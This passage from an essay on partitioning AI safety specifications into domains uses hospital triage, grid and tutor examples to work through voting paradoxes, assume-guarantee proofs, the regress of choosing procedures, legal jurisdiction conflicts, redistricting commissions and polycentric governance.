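People's preferences can link two domains even when no physical effect does. Suppose a region has only a few qualified inspectors, and a resident wants them at the hospital unless the grid operator gets none, in which case she wants them at the grid. Her preferences are not separable, because what she wants for triage depends on the decision about the grid, and a vote on triage alone can't record that dependence.

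*The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker, 1998) describes the risk of voting on issues one at a time. Suppose 13 people vote separately on whether to pay for inspections of the triage system, the grid software and the school tutor. Their preferred combinations are as follows.

| Systems the voter wants inspected | Voters |
|---|---|
| Triage only | 3 |
| Grid only | 3 |
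| Tutor only | 3 |
| Triage and grid | 1 |
| Triage and tutor | 1 |
| Grid and tutor | 1 |
| All three | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Each inspection gets six votes: three from the people who want only that one, two from people who want it along with one other, and one from the person who wants all three. Each fails seven to six, so the region ends up with no inspections, a combination that none of the 13 voted for. Brams and his colleagues found a real case in California, where no voter whose ballot they examined was on the winning side of every proposition.

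This might suggest drawing boundaries wherever preferences are separable. If everyone's preferences are separable and some combination of answers would beat every other in a majority vote, then voting on one issue at a time will find that combination. This works because a combination with the less popular answer on any issue loses to the same combination with that answer switched.

However, there may be no such combination. Suppose each of the 13 voters gains 3 units from every inspection they want and loses 1 unit from every inspection they don't want, regardless of whether the other systems are inspected. Their preferences are now separable, and they vote exactly as before. Inspecting all three systems would give a net gain of 1 unit to each person who wants one inspection, 5 units to each person who wants two, and 9 units to the person who wants all three. All 13 therefore prefer inspecting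 everything to inspecting nothing, but the separate votes result in no inspections.

With separate domains, the voters get stuck with no inspections, though they would all prefer the full package. Combining the three issues in one domain would let somebody propose that package, which would beat no inspections by 13 votes to none. But seven people would then vote to drop the tutor's inspection, a different seven to drop the grid's, and another seven to drop the triage system's, which leads back to no inspections and starts the cycle again.

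Researchers could test whether preferences are separable by asking people to rank combinations of outcomes. Separability is therefore largely a matter of fact, but the result depends on how the issues are divided and who is asked. In the earlier example with inspection hours, everyone's preferences were separable whether the issues were defined as the hours for each system or as the total and the difference, so separability gave no reason to prefer either division. If everyone in a triage group has reliable power, their views on triage may have nothing to do with the grid. But once the home dialysis patient joins, the group includes someone whose views on triage do depend on the grid, because how quickly she needs the hospital to respond depends on how often the grid operator cuts off her power.

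### Sen's paradox between two communities

Sen's theorem about private rights, illustrated by the conflict over Ana's and Ben's reading, also applies to communities. Suppose communities A and B share a power network and can afford at most one AI controller for it. They can have no controller (0), one in A (a) or one in B (b).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 0 | a | b |
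| Community B | a | b | 0 |

A distrusts the controller and would prefer that nobody run it, but would rather have its own engineers in charge than depend on B's. B wants a controller because it would make power cheaper for both communities, but would prefer that A have the trouble of running it.

If each community decides what happens on its own territory, A chooses 0 over a, and B chooses b over 0. But both communities prefer a to b. Local authority and unanimous agreement therefore produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats 0 and 0 beats a. In practice, A would probably refuse the controller and B would install it, so they would end up with b even though both prefer a.

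Separability doesn't prevent this. The rankings would be the same if A always lost 1 unit from a controller in its own territory and 2 from one in B's, while B always gained 2 units from a controller in A's territory and 1 from one in its own. The problem arises because each community cares what happens on the other's territory. If each cared only about its own, A would not object to a controller in B's, and local authority would work well.

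A and B could agree that A will run the controller and B will not. Both would be better off than with b. But once B had given up its own plans, A would prefer to switch the controller off, so B would need a way to hold A to its promise.

Another response is to disregard A's preferences about what happens in B. Whether that is fair depends on why A holds them. If a fault in B's controller could black out A's hospitals, A is worried about a spillover and has a good claim to a say. If A's residents just dislike a machine running a power grid, most people would probably regard their objection as meddling. Engineers can find out whether a fault would spread, but they can't settle whether disapproval counts as a harm. Some reasons fall in between. For example, A may fear that once B has a controller, insurers and suppliers will expect everyone to have one, and A will no longer be able to refuse.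 Somebody has to decide which of these reasons count before anyone can say whether A and B belong in separate domains.

### Proofs that combine

Computer scientists often have to split up a system because they can't check all of it at once. Two components with a million possible states each can have up to a trillion states together. Since the early 1980s, researchers have developed a method called assume-guarantee reasoning to verify the parts separately. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

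1. Prove that component 1 meets its guarantee G whenever an assumption A about its surroundings holds.
2. Prove that component 2 always makes A true. This is called discharging the assumption.
3. Conclude that the two components together meet G.

Nobody has to examine the combined system. An engineer can replace component 2 without redoing the first proof, as long as the new version still makes A true. If each domain's specification came with a proof of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose, people could use this method to connect the domains.

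Suppose a hospital proves that fewer than one in 100,000 patients with a life-threatening condition will wait more than ten minutes. Its triage system has 30 minutes of backup battery power, so the proof assumes that no power cut lasts longer than that. The grid operator's own specification lets it cut off each district in turn for up to an hour during a shortage, and it has proved that its software never exceeds this limit. Both proofs are correct, but even together they guarantee nothing about how long patients will wait during a power cut of more than 30 minutes.

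They could close the gap in several ways. The hospital could pay for batteries that last an hour. The operator could limit every cut to 30 minutes, but would then have to make twice as many. It could also exempt the hospital, which would leave other districts without power for longer, perhaps including the one where the dialysis patient lives.

The limit on power cuts is a term between the two domains that the hospital assumes and the operator guarantees. Neither group can set it alone, because the hospital's proof is useless for the actual hospital until the operator makes the assumption true, and the operator's promise determines how much the hospital spends on batteries. Both groups therefore have to negotiate the term, together with at least the districts that would lose power instead. Ten domains have 45 possible pairs, and although most pairs would need no such term, each one that did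 would require deciding again who should take part in the negotiation.

The grid operator may also have more bargaining power, because the grid can run without a particular hospital but the hospital can't run for long without power. If they fail to agree, the hospital will probably have to pay for the batteries.

Sometimes each side's guarantee depends on the other's. The operator might guarantee short power cuts only if the hospital keeps its demand below 5 megawatts, while the hospital can stay below that limit only if cuts are short, because recharging empty batteries takes a lot of power. Verification researchers have found conditions under which this kind of circular arrangement works. If both sides start out keeping their promises, and each continues for as long as the other has kept its own so far, neither can be the first to fail. This argument works for promises that something bad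 will never happen, but it can fail for promises that something good will eventually happen, since two parties that each promise to act after the other may both wait forever.

### Failures with a common cause

Guarantees that involve probabilities are harder to combine. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, such as different sensors on a self-driving car, that each fail with a probability of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, the probability that both components fail is at most 1/n². Similarly, if a hospital loses power only when the grid and its own generator both fail, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of a blackout is one in a million.

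If the two failures aren't independent, the chance of a blackout could be as high as one in 1,000. A storm, for example, might both cut the power lines and flood the generator. If the grid operator and the hospital rely on the same developer's AI model, one faulty update could also affect the grid's controls and the software that starts the generator on the same night. Each group could check its own domain thoroughly without noticing this shared dependence. Independence is another assumption about both domains, so somebody needs access to both to check it.

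Checking whether two proofs combine is the most objective way to assess a boundary, because it is a mathematical question. But the answer depends on what people want to prove. If the hospital's specification limits only waiting times, its proof needs an assumption about power. Protecting patient records as well requires further assumptions about the telephone network and the company that stores the backups. Whoever decides which harms the specification covers therefore also determines which neighbours the domain depends on.

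Verifiers can also divide a system almost anywhere if they write down enough assumptions. It is useful to compare boundaries by how many assumptions they require and how hard those are to meet. By that standard, a boundary between triage and the grid is fairly good, since it may need only a few assumptions about power. A boundary between triage and ambulance dispatch is probably worse, since each constantly affects the other's workload.

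### Natural joints

Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect that good boundaries exist. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within their parts are much stronger than interactions between them. He illustrated this with a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperature differences within each room disappear within hours, while those between rooms take days to even out. One can therefore study each room by itself in the short run, and in the long run only a room's average temperature matters to the others.

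If AI deployments had natural boundaries between domains, people could look for them instead of arguing about where to put them. Such boundaries are less likely because many deployments share a general-purpose model. A hospital and a school may have almost nothing to do with each other day to day, but an update to the model they share can change how both their systems behave overnight.

Even where natural boundaries between domains exist, their location depends on how one measures the strength of an interaction. A hospital's triage system might exchange thousands of messages a day with ambulance dispatch and hardly any with the grid operator, so measuring by traffic puts the boundary between the hospital and the grid. But the connection with the grid may be stronger when measured by the harm a failure could do, since losing power for a day could close the hospital.

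The boundary also depends on the time scale. If the hospital's generator has fuel for three days, the hospital and the grid are nearly separate during a short power cut and effectively one system during a cut that lasts a week. Someone who worries mainly about everyday delays could reasonably put them in separate domains, while someone who worries about rare disasters would want one specification for both.

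People can also create separations between domains where none exist. A larger fuel tank would let the hospital run without the grid for longer, and a developer could let each sector test a new version of its model before switching over. This makes some boundary disputes easier to settle, because the parties can change the system instead of arguing over how strongly its parts interact. It also costs money, and the hospital's patients and the grid's customers would have to agree on how much separation is worth buying and who should pay.

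## If a procedure sets the boundaries, who chooses the procedure?

Principles about membership and evidence about how systems interact can narrow the choice of partition, but somebody still has to make that choice. People who can't agree on a partition might at least agree on a procedure for choosing one, such as a vote among hospitals or a ruling by an independent panel, but then somebody has to choose the procedure.

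The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings made this point in 1956 about national self-determination, the doctrine that each people should choose its own government. Letting the people decide seemed reasonable, he wrote in *The Approach to Self-Government*, but "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". For AI safety specifications, the regress looks like this:

| Decision | Example | What people must settle first |
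|---|---|---|
| Specification | Triage systems may miss one emergency in 10,000 | Which deployments it covers and who negotiates it |
| Partition | All hospitals in the region form one domain | Who chooses the partition, and by what rule |
| Rule for choosing the partition | Two-thirds of the region's hospitals must agree | Who adopts this rule, and by what rule |
| Rule for choosing that rule | A simple majority of the region's residents | Who adopts this one, and so on |

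*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) credits Buchanan and Tullock with first raising the problem for constitutions. Buchanan and Tullock saw that a rule for choosing rules must also be chosen, but then concentrated on unanimous consent. Unanimity doesn't end the regress, because someone has to decide whose consent counts.

The regress can cause two problems, one of which concerns justification. If a decision is legitimate only when a legitimate procedure produced it, and a procedure is legitimate only when an earlier legitimate procedure chose it, then no decision is ever legitimate. People can avoid this only by justifying some level in another way, such as by a principle about who should take part.

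The other problem is practical, since people may never stop arguing about procedure. They can leave that argument unsettled when the competing procedures give the same result. If a vote among hospitals and a vote among residents would both make the region one domain, it doesn't matter which vote takes place. This also helps with justification, because anyone who considers either vote legitimate has a reason to accept the result. It gives no such reason to a patient abroad who thinks both votes excluded people who should have been included.

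### Groups that define themselves

A group that could determine its own membership would need no earlier decision. *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (Kasher and Rubinstein, 1997) studies this possibility with questions of collective identity in mind, such as who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return. In its model, everyone in a society gives an opinion on whether each person, including themselves, belongs to the group, and a rule turns these opinions into a list of members.

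They proved that only the liberal rule, under which people belong if and only if they say they do, meets five conditions they considered reasonable. One of the conditions is liberal in spirit: if anybody claims to belong, the group can't be empty, and if anybody claims not to, it can't include everyone. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) later showed that three of the five conditions are enough to single out the liberal rule. The result still depends on which conditions are chosen. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) replaced the liberal condition with other limits on who may influence what, and found different rules in some cases and no possible rule in another.

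The liberal rule works poorly when seats are limited. Suppose the patient advocate, the nurse and the manager agree that only some of them should negotiate. The advocate names herself and the nurse, the nurse names herself and the manager, and the manager names himself and the advocate. Each gets two of the three votes, so majority rule admits them all. The liberal rule does too, because each person names themselves. Kasher and Rubinstein show that this problem is general. A rule must be a dictatorship if it always leaves someone in and someone out, follows unanimous opinion about each candidate, and judges each candidate only on people's opinions of that candidate.

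Kasher had earlier suggested building the group in steps. It starts with the people whom everybody accepts, adds anyone whom at least one of them accepts, and repeats until nobody new qualifies. For triage, everyone might accept the nurse, the nurse might accept the ambulance crews, and the crews might accept the dispatchers. This resembles the requirements engineers' search for stakeholders and can expand the group just as far. Kasher and Rubinstein also acknowledge that it is hard to justify starting with the undisputed members rather than, say, everyone who claims to belong.

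*Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler 1998) describes a range of rules between self-definition and majority vote. A person's view of herself prevails if at least *s* people, including her, share it. Otherwise the opposite view prevails. If five parties, including an insurer, are deciding whether the insurer belongs, it can admit itself when *s* is 1, needs one other supporter when *s* is 2, and needs a majority when *s* is 3.

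They then ask what it would mean for a group to define itself, using Tolkien's Hobbits as their example. Whether a rule lets Hobbits decide who is a Hobbit can be tested, although the idea sounds circular. The test applies the rule to get a list of Hobbits, lets the non-Hobbits change their minds about anyone on the list, and then applies the rule again. If Hobbits define themselves, the list stays the same. Among rules that also meet three fairly standard conditions, only the liberal rule passes. A group's right to define itself therefore reduces to each individual's right to join or stay out.

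The liberal rule, under which each person decides whether they themselves qualify, is one way to end the regress over membership. Under majority rule, the result depends on who may give an opinion, so somebody first has to draw up a list of voters. *How Hard Is It to Control A Group?* (2016) studies how hard it is to compute which people to add, remove or separate to change who qualifies. Under the liberal rule, adding voters can't change anyone else's status, so nobody gains by tampering with the list.

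Under the liberal rule, however, nobody controls the group's size or balance. An AI company could send every subsidiary to the triage negotiation, and a grid operator that preferred not to discuss power cuts could stay away. The members would still need a rule for reaching decisions, and those who expected to lose a vote could recruit allies to join the group.

A group can also decide membership by agreeing on criteria and voting on each separately. Suppose a member should be both affected by triage and knowledgeable about it. The advocate thinks the insurer is affected but not knowledgeable, the nurse thinks it is knowledgeable but not affected, and the manager thinks it is both. The insurer meets each criterion by two votes to one, but only the manager would vote to admit it. Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, found that among non-degenerate rules that treat voters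 alike, only the liberal rule avoids inconsistencies of this kind. Under any of the others, whoever chooses between voting on the criteria and voting on membership directly may decide the outcome.

### Dividing deployments by vote

Kasher and Rubinstein also consider how to divide a society into any number of classes, which is closer to choosing a partition. The same mathematics applies to dividing AI deployments. Suppose three officials have to decide which of triage, ambulance dispatch and the power grid should share a domain.

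| Official | Preferred division |
|---|---|
| First | All three together |
| Second | Triage with dispatch; grid separate |
| Third | Triage separate; dispatch with grid |

If the officials vote on one pair at a time, two out of three put triage with dispatch, two out of three put dispatch with the grid, and two out of three keep triage and the grid apart. No partition fits all three results. The officials could merge everything that a chain of majority votes connects, which would produce a single domain, but most of them want at least one split.

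Suppose a rule puts two deployments in the same domain whenever everyone wants them together, and decides each pair only on people's views about that pair. Such a rule must be oligarchic, meaning that two deployments share a domain exactly when all members of a fixed group agree that they should. The group could be one person, which makes the rule a dictatorship, or everybody.

Giving everybody a veto favours separation, because one person can block a merger or force a split. A grid operator could keep its software out of the hospitals' domain even if every hospital, patient and regulator wanted a shared specification. This suits people who fear outside interference more than it suits those who suffer from spillovers, such as the home dialysis patient who needs the grid.

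### Rules that choose themselves

If people can't agree on a voting rule, they could test whether each rule would choose itself. People rank the rival rules by the outcomes they expect from them, and the rule being tested picks a winner from those rankings. *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) calls a rule self-selective if it picks itself. Borda count, for example, would fail this test if it picked one of its rivals.

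A voting rule that chooses itself on one occasion has passed only a weak test. In the example with 23 voters by Conitzer and colleagues, instant runoff picks option A, ranked pairs picks B and Borda count picks C. If the voters had to choose among these three rules, they would rank them in the same order as the options the rules pick, so those who preferred A to B would prefer instant runoff to ranked pairs. Each rule would therefore pick itself. The same would happen at every higher level, so the voters could go on forever without getting closer to a decision.

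Koray looks for a rule that would select itself whatever people preferred and whichever rival rules it faced. He considers rules that are neutral, so they don't favour any option because of its name, and unanimous, so they pick an option if everyone ranks it first. Of these, only dictatorships always select themselves. A dictatorship does so because the dictator can't do better than a rule that always gives her what she wants.

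A rule has to beat a huge range of rivals to pass this test, including some that nobody would seriously propose. *Self-selective social choice functions* eases the test by assuming that a constitution already excludes inefficient rules. That seems reasonable for AI domains, since nobody needs to defend majority voting against a rule that picks an option everyone dislikes. But the people choosing a procedure would first have to agree on the constitution.

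### Rules that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson set a lower standard, which a rule can meet without winning a contest against all its rivals. They call a rule self-stable if it stays in place once people are using it because too few of them want to replace it.

In their model, people vote on whether to keep the status quo or make a change, and a rule states how many votes a change needs. People choose the rule before they know which changes will come up. Each person *i* knows only the probability *pᵢ* that they will favour a change, and these probabilities are independent. If a change needs *s* votes, person *i*'s chance of getting their way is

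Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 others favour it)

People who expect to want many changes generally prefer a low threshold, and cautious people prefer a high one. A threshold of *s* votes is self-stable if fewer than *s* people prefer any given alternative. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters, who could be members of a triage group deciding how many votes should be needed to amend their specification.

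| Member | Chance of favouring an amendment | Preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Three patients' representatives | 1/2 each | 2 votes |
| Nurse | 3/8 | 3 votes |
| Hospital manager | 3/16 | 4 votes |

No threshold is self-stable. If the threshold is two votes, the nurse and the manager have enough votes to raise it to three. Once it is three, the patients' representatives have enough votes to lower it back to two. A threshold of four doesn't last because everybody except the manager would rather have three. Thresholds of one and five don't last either, because everybody wants to change them.

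Such a dispute can continue even when one side has little to gain. Lowering the threshold from three to two raises each representative's chance of getting their way from 67.8% to 68.0%, but it lowers the nurse's chance by about 11 percentage points and the manager's by about 25. If calling a vote took an afternoon, the representatives would probably not bother, and the threshold would stay at three.

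Whether a procedure is self-stable also depends on who belongs to the group. Without the manager, the representatives would still prefer a threshold of two and the nurse would still prefer three. Because only she would want to raise it, two would be self-stable. A group can therefore settle its procedure by excluding its most cautious member, but that is not a good reason to exclude him. Barbera and Jackson take the population of voters as fixed, so their results can't be used to decide whether the manager should belong to the group.

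Their results are more encouraging when everyone has the same chance of wanting a change. If the number of voters is also odd, simple majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if that chance is very small, because each person reasons that they are more likely to be on the larger side of any disagreement. In another example, four people almost never want a change and six almost always do. Majority rule doesn't last in this group because the six would vote to replace it with a threshold of four, but thresholds of seven and eight do last.

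Many constitutions set one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson prove that combining simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for changing that rule is always self-stable. The triage group could also let two votes amend the specification but require three to change that threshold, so the nurse and the manager could no longer raise it by themselves.

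A demanding rule is weaker if a less demanding procedure can change it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could lower that threshold with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% that year with 53.4% of the vote.

The regress continues in principle, because somebody has to choose the threshold for changing thresholds. In Barbera and Jackson's model, that threshold effectively applies at every higher level. Kultti and Miettinen later showed that self-stable arrangements with more levels exist, and offered an explanation for why so many real constitutions have only two.

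Self-stability is easier to achieve than self-selection because a rule already in use has an advantage over its rivals. Self-stability therefore reasonably explains why procedures last, but it does much less to justify them, since a dictatorship would also be self-stable if only the dictator could win a vote.

### When higher levels agree

People who disagree about procedure may still find that their disagreement makes no difference after a step or two. Suppose seven people are choosing a limit on missed emergencies. Five rank strict first, medium second and lax third. The other two rank medium first, lax second and strict third. They consider three voting rules:

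- Plurality picks the option with the most first places, which is strict.
- Borda count picks strict as well, by ten points to nine for medium and two for lax.
- Anti-plurality picks the option with the fewest last places, which is medium, because nobody ranks it last.

They therefore vote on which rule to use, and each person prefers the rules that lead to the outcome they like better. The five prefer plurality and Borda count to anti-plurality, and the two prefer the reverse. Under any of the three rules, this second vote selects plurality or Borda count. Anti-plurality loses even when it is the rule used for the vote, because five people rank it last. Either winner leads to the strict limit, so the seven have no reason to argue about which rule to use for the second vote.

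Theorists call this regress convergence, and it is common. Suppose a very large electorate uses the same three rules to choose among three options, and each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. The rules produce different winners in about 46.5% of cases. But in about 98.2% of all cases, the higher levels can converge on one outcome within finitely many steps. In the remaining 1.8%, the three rules select three different options and the higher levels cannot converge, as with the 23 voters in the example by Conitzer and colleagues.

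Real opinions aren't random, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to AI negotiations. The result also depends on everyone already agreeing on the list of three rules. More importantly, the same people vote at every level. In the example, the five who wanted a strict limit got it because they outnumbered the other two each time. If the hospital said that four insurers also deserved a vote, and the insurers ranked the options as those two do, all three rules would pick the medium limit. Convergence can settle a dispute about the voting rule, but not one about who gets to vote, which is the harder part of choosing negotiating groups.

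### Courts that rule on their own powers

Institutions have had to stop the regress without first proving that they could. A court often has to decide whether it has jurisdiction before it can hear a case. Lawyers call this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, German for the competence to determine one's own competence. The statute of the International Court of Justice, for example, gives the court the final decision in any dispute over its jurisdiction. This works as long as the states involved accept the statute.

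It works less well when two courts both claim final authority. The EU's Court of Justice holds that only it can declare an act of an EU institution invalid, since EU law would otherwise mean different things in different countries. Germany's Constitutional Court says the EU has only the powers its members gave it, so a national court must be able to check whether the EU has exceeded them. Each argument is sensible if one starts from that court's founding document, the EU treaties for the first and the German constitution for the second.

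The courts came into conflict on 5 May 2020 over the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank (ECB) bought government bonds. The Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German court held that this ruling exceeded the Court of Justice's powers and did not bind Germany. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the programme after three months unless the ECB showed that its economic side effects were proportionate. Three days later, the Court of Justice said in a statement that only it could rule on the validity of EU acts.

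Neither court backed down. The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the central bank kept buying bonds. In 2021, the European Commission opened a case against Germany, then closed it when the German government affirmed that EU law takes priority and promised to do what it could to prevent another such ruling. Politicians and officials ended the dispute without settling the legal question.

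Two bodies that both claim to set the boundaries of AI domains might reach a similar truce. The EU and Germany had strong reasons to compromise, because they share a currency, a market and decades of treaties. Governments that disagree about who may regulate an AI company can have much less to lose by ignoring each other.

### Laws that refer to each other

Sometimes each authority tries to hand over a case instead of claiming it. When a case involves several countries, a court uses its own country's rules to decide which country's law applies. If those rules point to another country's law, and that country's rules point back, the case could go back and forth forever. Lawyers call such a referral renvoi, French for "sending back".

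The best-known example is the case of Franz Xaver Forgo, who was born out of wedlock in Bavaria, lived mostly in France and died there in 1869 without a will. Under French rules, Bavarian law governed his movable property because he had never formally established a legal domicile in France. Bavarian inheritance law allowed his mother's relatives to inherit, but Bavaria's rules for international cases referred to the law of the place where he had actually lived. In 1878, France's highest civil court accepted the referral back to French law and made no further referral. It applied French inheritance law, which excluded the relatives and gave the property to the French state.

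The relatives had argued that "Bavarian law" should mean only Bavaria's inheritance law. Many legal systems have since adopted their approach for at least some kinds of case. When the EU's main regulation on contracts directs a court to another country's law, for instance, the court applies that country's contract law and ignores its referral rules.

Both methods end the loop by limiting how many referrals a court will follow, and both have a drawback. If a Bavarian court had used the French method in Forgo's case, it would have looked to French law under its own rules, accepted the referral back and applied Bavarian inheritance law. The relatives would have won there and lost in France, so the result would have depended on where the case began.

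AI specifications could easily contain a similar loop. A hospital's specification might refer questions about power supply to the grid's, which might refer questions about patient safety back to the hospital's. If the operator then had to decide whether to cut power to a ward, neither specification would contain an answer. The two groups could prevent this by agreeing that a referral covers only the other side's limits and not its further referrals. This part of the boundary problem is relatively easy because both groups usually want some answer, but it is harder when each referral would leave the other side to pay.

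### Commissions that draw electoral districts

In most American states, the legislature draws the boundaries of electoral districts, including its own members' districts. A party in control can pack its opponents' voters into a few districts and spread the rest thinly over many, a practice called gerrymandering. As in the splits of the nine hospital users, the choice of groups changes the result without changing anyone's opinion.

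Several states have given the task to independent commissions, which raises the question of who chooses the commissioners. California uses several steps:

1. State auditors screen the applicants and select 60: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 people from neither party.
2. Leaders of the legislature can strike out up to 24 of them.
3. A lottery picks eight commissioners from those who remain.
4. These eight choose six more, for a total of five Democrats, five Republicans and four others.

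A map then needs at least three votes from each of the three groups. The lottery makes it hard to choose commissioners who will favour a particular map, although the auditors still influence the result by choosing who enters the lottery.

Voters created this system by statewide ballot, as Arizona's voters had created theirs in 2000. Arizona's legislature objected that the US Constitution gives the power to regulate congressional elections to each state's "Legislature". In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against the legislature by five votes to four, holding that the word covers the state's whole lawmaking process, including ballot initiatives. The regress was able to end with the state's voters because nobody disputed the state's borders. A statewide ballot needs no districts, so gerrymandering can't affect it. AI deployments that cross borders have no electorate that everyone already accepts.

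The commissions appear to reduce partisan bias, mainly by preventing a single party from controlling redistricting. Nicholas Stephanopoulos's *The Causes and Consequences of Gerrymandering* (2018) examined district plans since 1972 and found that single-party control greatly benefited the party in control, while other arrangements had small and inconsistent effects.

Michigan offers a comparison from before and after. One common measure of bias, the efficiency gap, compares how many votes each party wastes on losing candidates or on unnecessarily large wins. When turnout is equal across districts, it comes to

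efficiency gap = (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%)

In 2018, under a map drawn by a Republican legislature, Democrats won about 52.6% of the two-party vote for the state House but only 52 of its 110 seats. The gap was about 8% against them, or around nine seats. In 2022, under a new commission's first map, they won about 51% of the vote and 56 seats, a gap of about 1%. Two elections in one state can't prove that the commission caused the whole improvement, since the candidates and issues also changed.

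Less biased maps don't necessarily make elections more competitive. John Henderson, Brian Hamel and Aaron Goldzimer reported in 2018 that independent commissions protected sitting members about as much as legislatures did. Courts can also overrule a commission. In 2023, federal judges found that Michigan's commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 districts around Detroit, and ordered new ones.

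California's voters later overrode their own commission. In 2025, Texas redrew its congressional districts to gain up to five Republican seats. California's legislature responded with a map designed to gain about as many for the Democrats, and in November voters approved it for elections through 2030. Control of Congress depends on the districts in every state, so once Texas used a partisan procedure, California's fair one came to look like a disadvantage, through no fault of the commission.

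## Can workable boundaries form without anyone drawing them?

Commissions, courts and votes need somebody with the standing to set them up. Advocates of polycentric governance think people can often manage without that step. In a polycentric arrangement, many centres of authority overlap and none is in charge of all the others. Hospitals, software firms, professional bodies and regulators would each make rules for the matters they deal with, and boundaries between domains would form where those rules stopped applying. Nobody would have to choose a whole partition, so people wouldn't need to agree on a method for choosing one.

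### A patchwork of communities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues make this case for AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). Most of them work at Google DeepMind but don't speak for it. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. If it were true, a dispute over a triage limit would come from a mistake that better reasoning could correct. They point to disagreements that persist despite more education and information, and to conflicting ideas of fairness, such as equal shares, shares according to need and rewards for effort. They compare the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry, which one can drop and still have a consistent theory. They think a theory without the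 axiom is more useful for AI, though they don't claim to have disproved it.

They would replace the question of how to align AI with human values by the question of how people can live together. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations share a road, and a legislature lets opponents pass laws without settling their differences. On this view, an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps to write comedy and unacceptable from one that gives technical support, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles:

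- Contextual grounding: the system has information about where it is, whom it is dealing with and what the local customs are.
- Community customisation: each community shapes the norms of the systems it uses, within "broader societal constraints".
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority, "each with defined roles and responsibilities".

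A patchwork has an advantage over a partition chosen by vote. Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce one ranking for the whole group, and a patchwork doesn't need such a ranking. Each community decides about its own systems, and courts or negotiators deal with conflicts as they arise. Nobody has to foresee every spillover, because the people harmed by one can complain. A badly chosen domain in one region also does limited damage, and other regions can copy whatever works better.

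However, somebody has to define the "defined roles", and Leibo and colleagues don't say who. They do say that many specialised systems could branch off from one foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers adapt, and that its provider would "maintain fundamental safety guardrails". The provider would presumably decide which guardrails are fundamental, and so where the communities' authority begins. Governments have a much vaguer place, as regulators among the overlapping authorities and perhaps as the source of the broader constraints.

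Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopt the same four principles in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they want "many legitimate centers of oversight" with no single chokepoint. They think individual users and communities, rather than developers, should decide what a system aims at. But that principle doesn't specify whether a pupil, her parents or her school should set the aims of the AI tutor they all use.

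### Authorities for places and authorities for tasks

Overlapping authorities can take different forms. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguished two types of multi-level governance.

| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| What an authority covers | Many matters in one territory | One task |
| Membership | One authority per person at each level | Several overlapping authorities per person |
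| Levels | A few | Any number |
| Lifespan | Usually long | As long as the task requires |
| Possible AI version | City, regional and national governments that each regulate all AI in their territory | Separate bodies for triage, patient records and hospitals' power supply |

The patchwork is closer to Type II. It would suit the home dialysis patient, who could belong to the triage group, the grid group and a new group for people who depend on electrical medical equipment, without anyone changing the boundaries of the first two.

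The drawback is that the bodies have to coordinate. Hooghe and Marks thought that Type II governance limits this work by giving each body a task that interacts little with the others' tasks, much like the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Triage and ambulance dispatch don't fit that description. Hooghe and Marks also observed that Type II bodies generally operate within a legal framework set by Type I governments. An American water district, for example, can have flexible borders because a state with fixed borders has authorized it by law.

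### Clear boundaries around shared resources

Much of the evidence for polycentric governance comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she asked what long-lasting arrangements for sharing forests, fisheries and irrigation water had in common, and proposed eight design principles. The first is that boundaries must be clearly defined, so that people know who may use the resource and where it ends. These two limits correspond to the two boundaries of a partition.

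Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies that bear on the principles and rated each study's support for them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73, slightly below "moderately supportive". Nine theoretical studies were much more critical than the empirical ones. The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases. The table shows results for the boundary principle and for the eighth principle, which calls for nested layers of institutions. Each row covers only the cases with enough information.

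| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Several nested layers of institutions | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Of the principles tested, clear membership has by far the strongest association with success, and nesting, the principle closest to polycentric governance, has the weakest. These are correlations, and success could partly cause clear membership, because a village that manages its forest well has more opportunity to settle who belongs.

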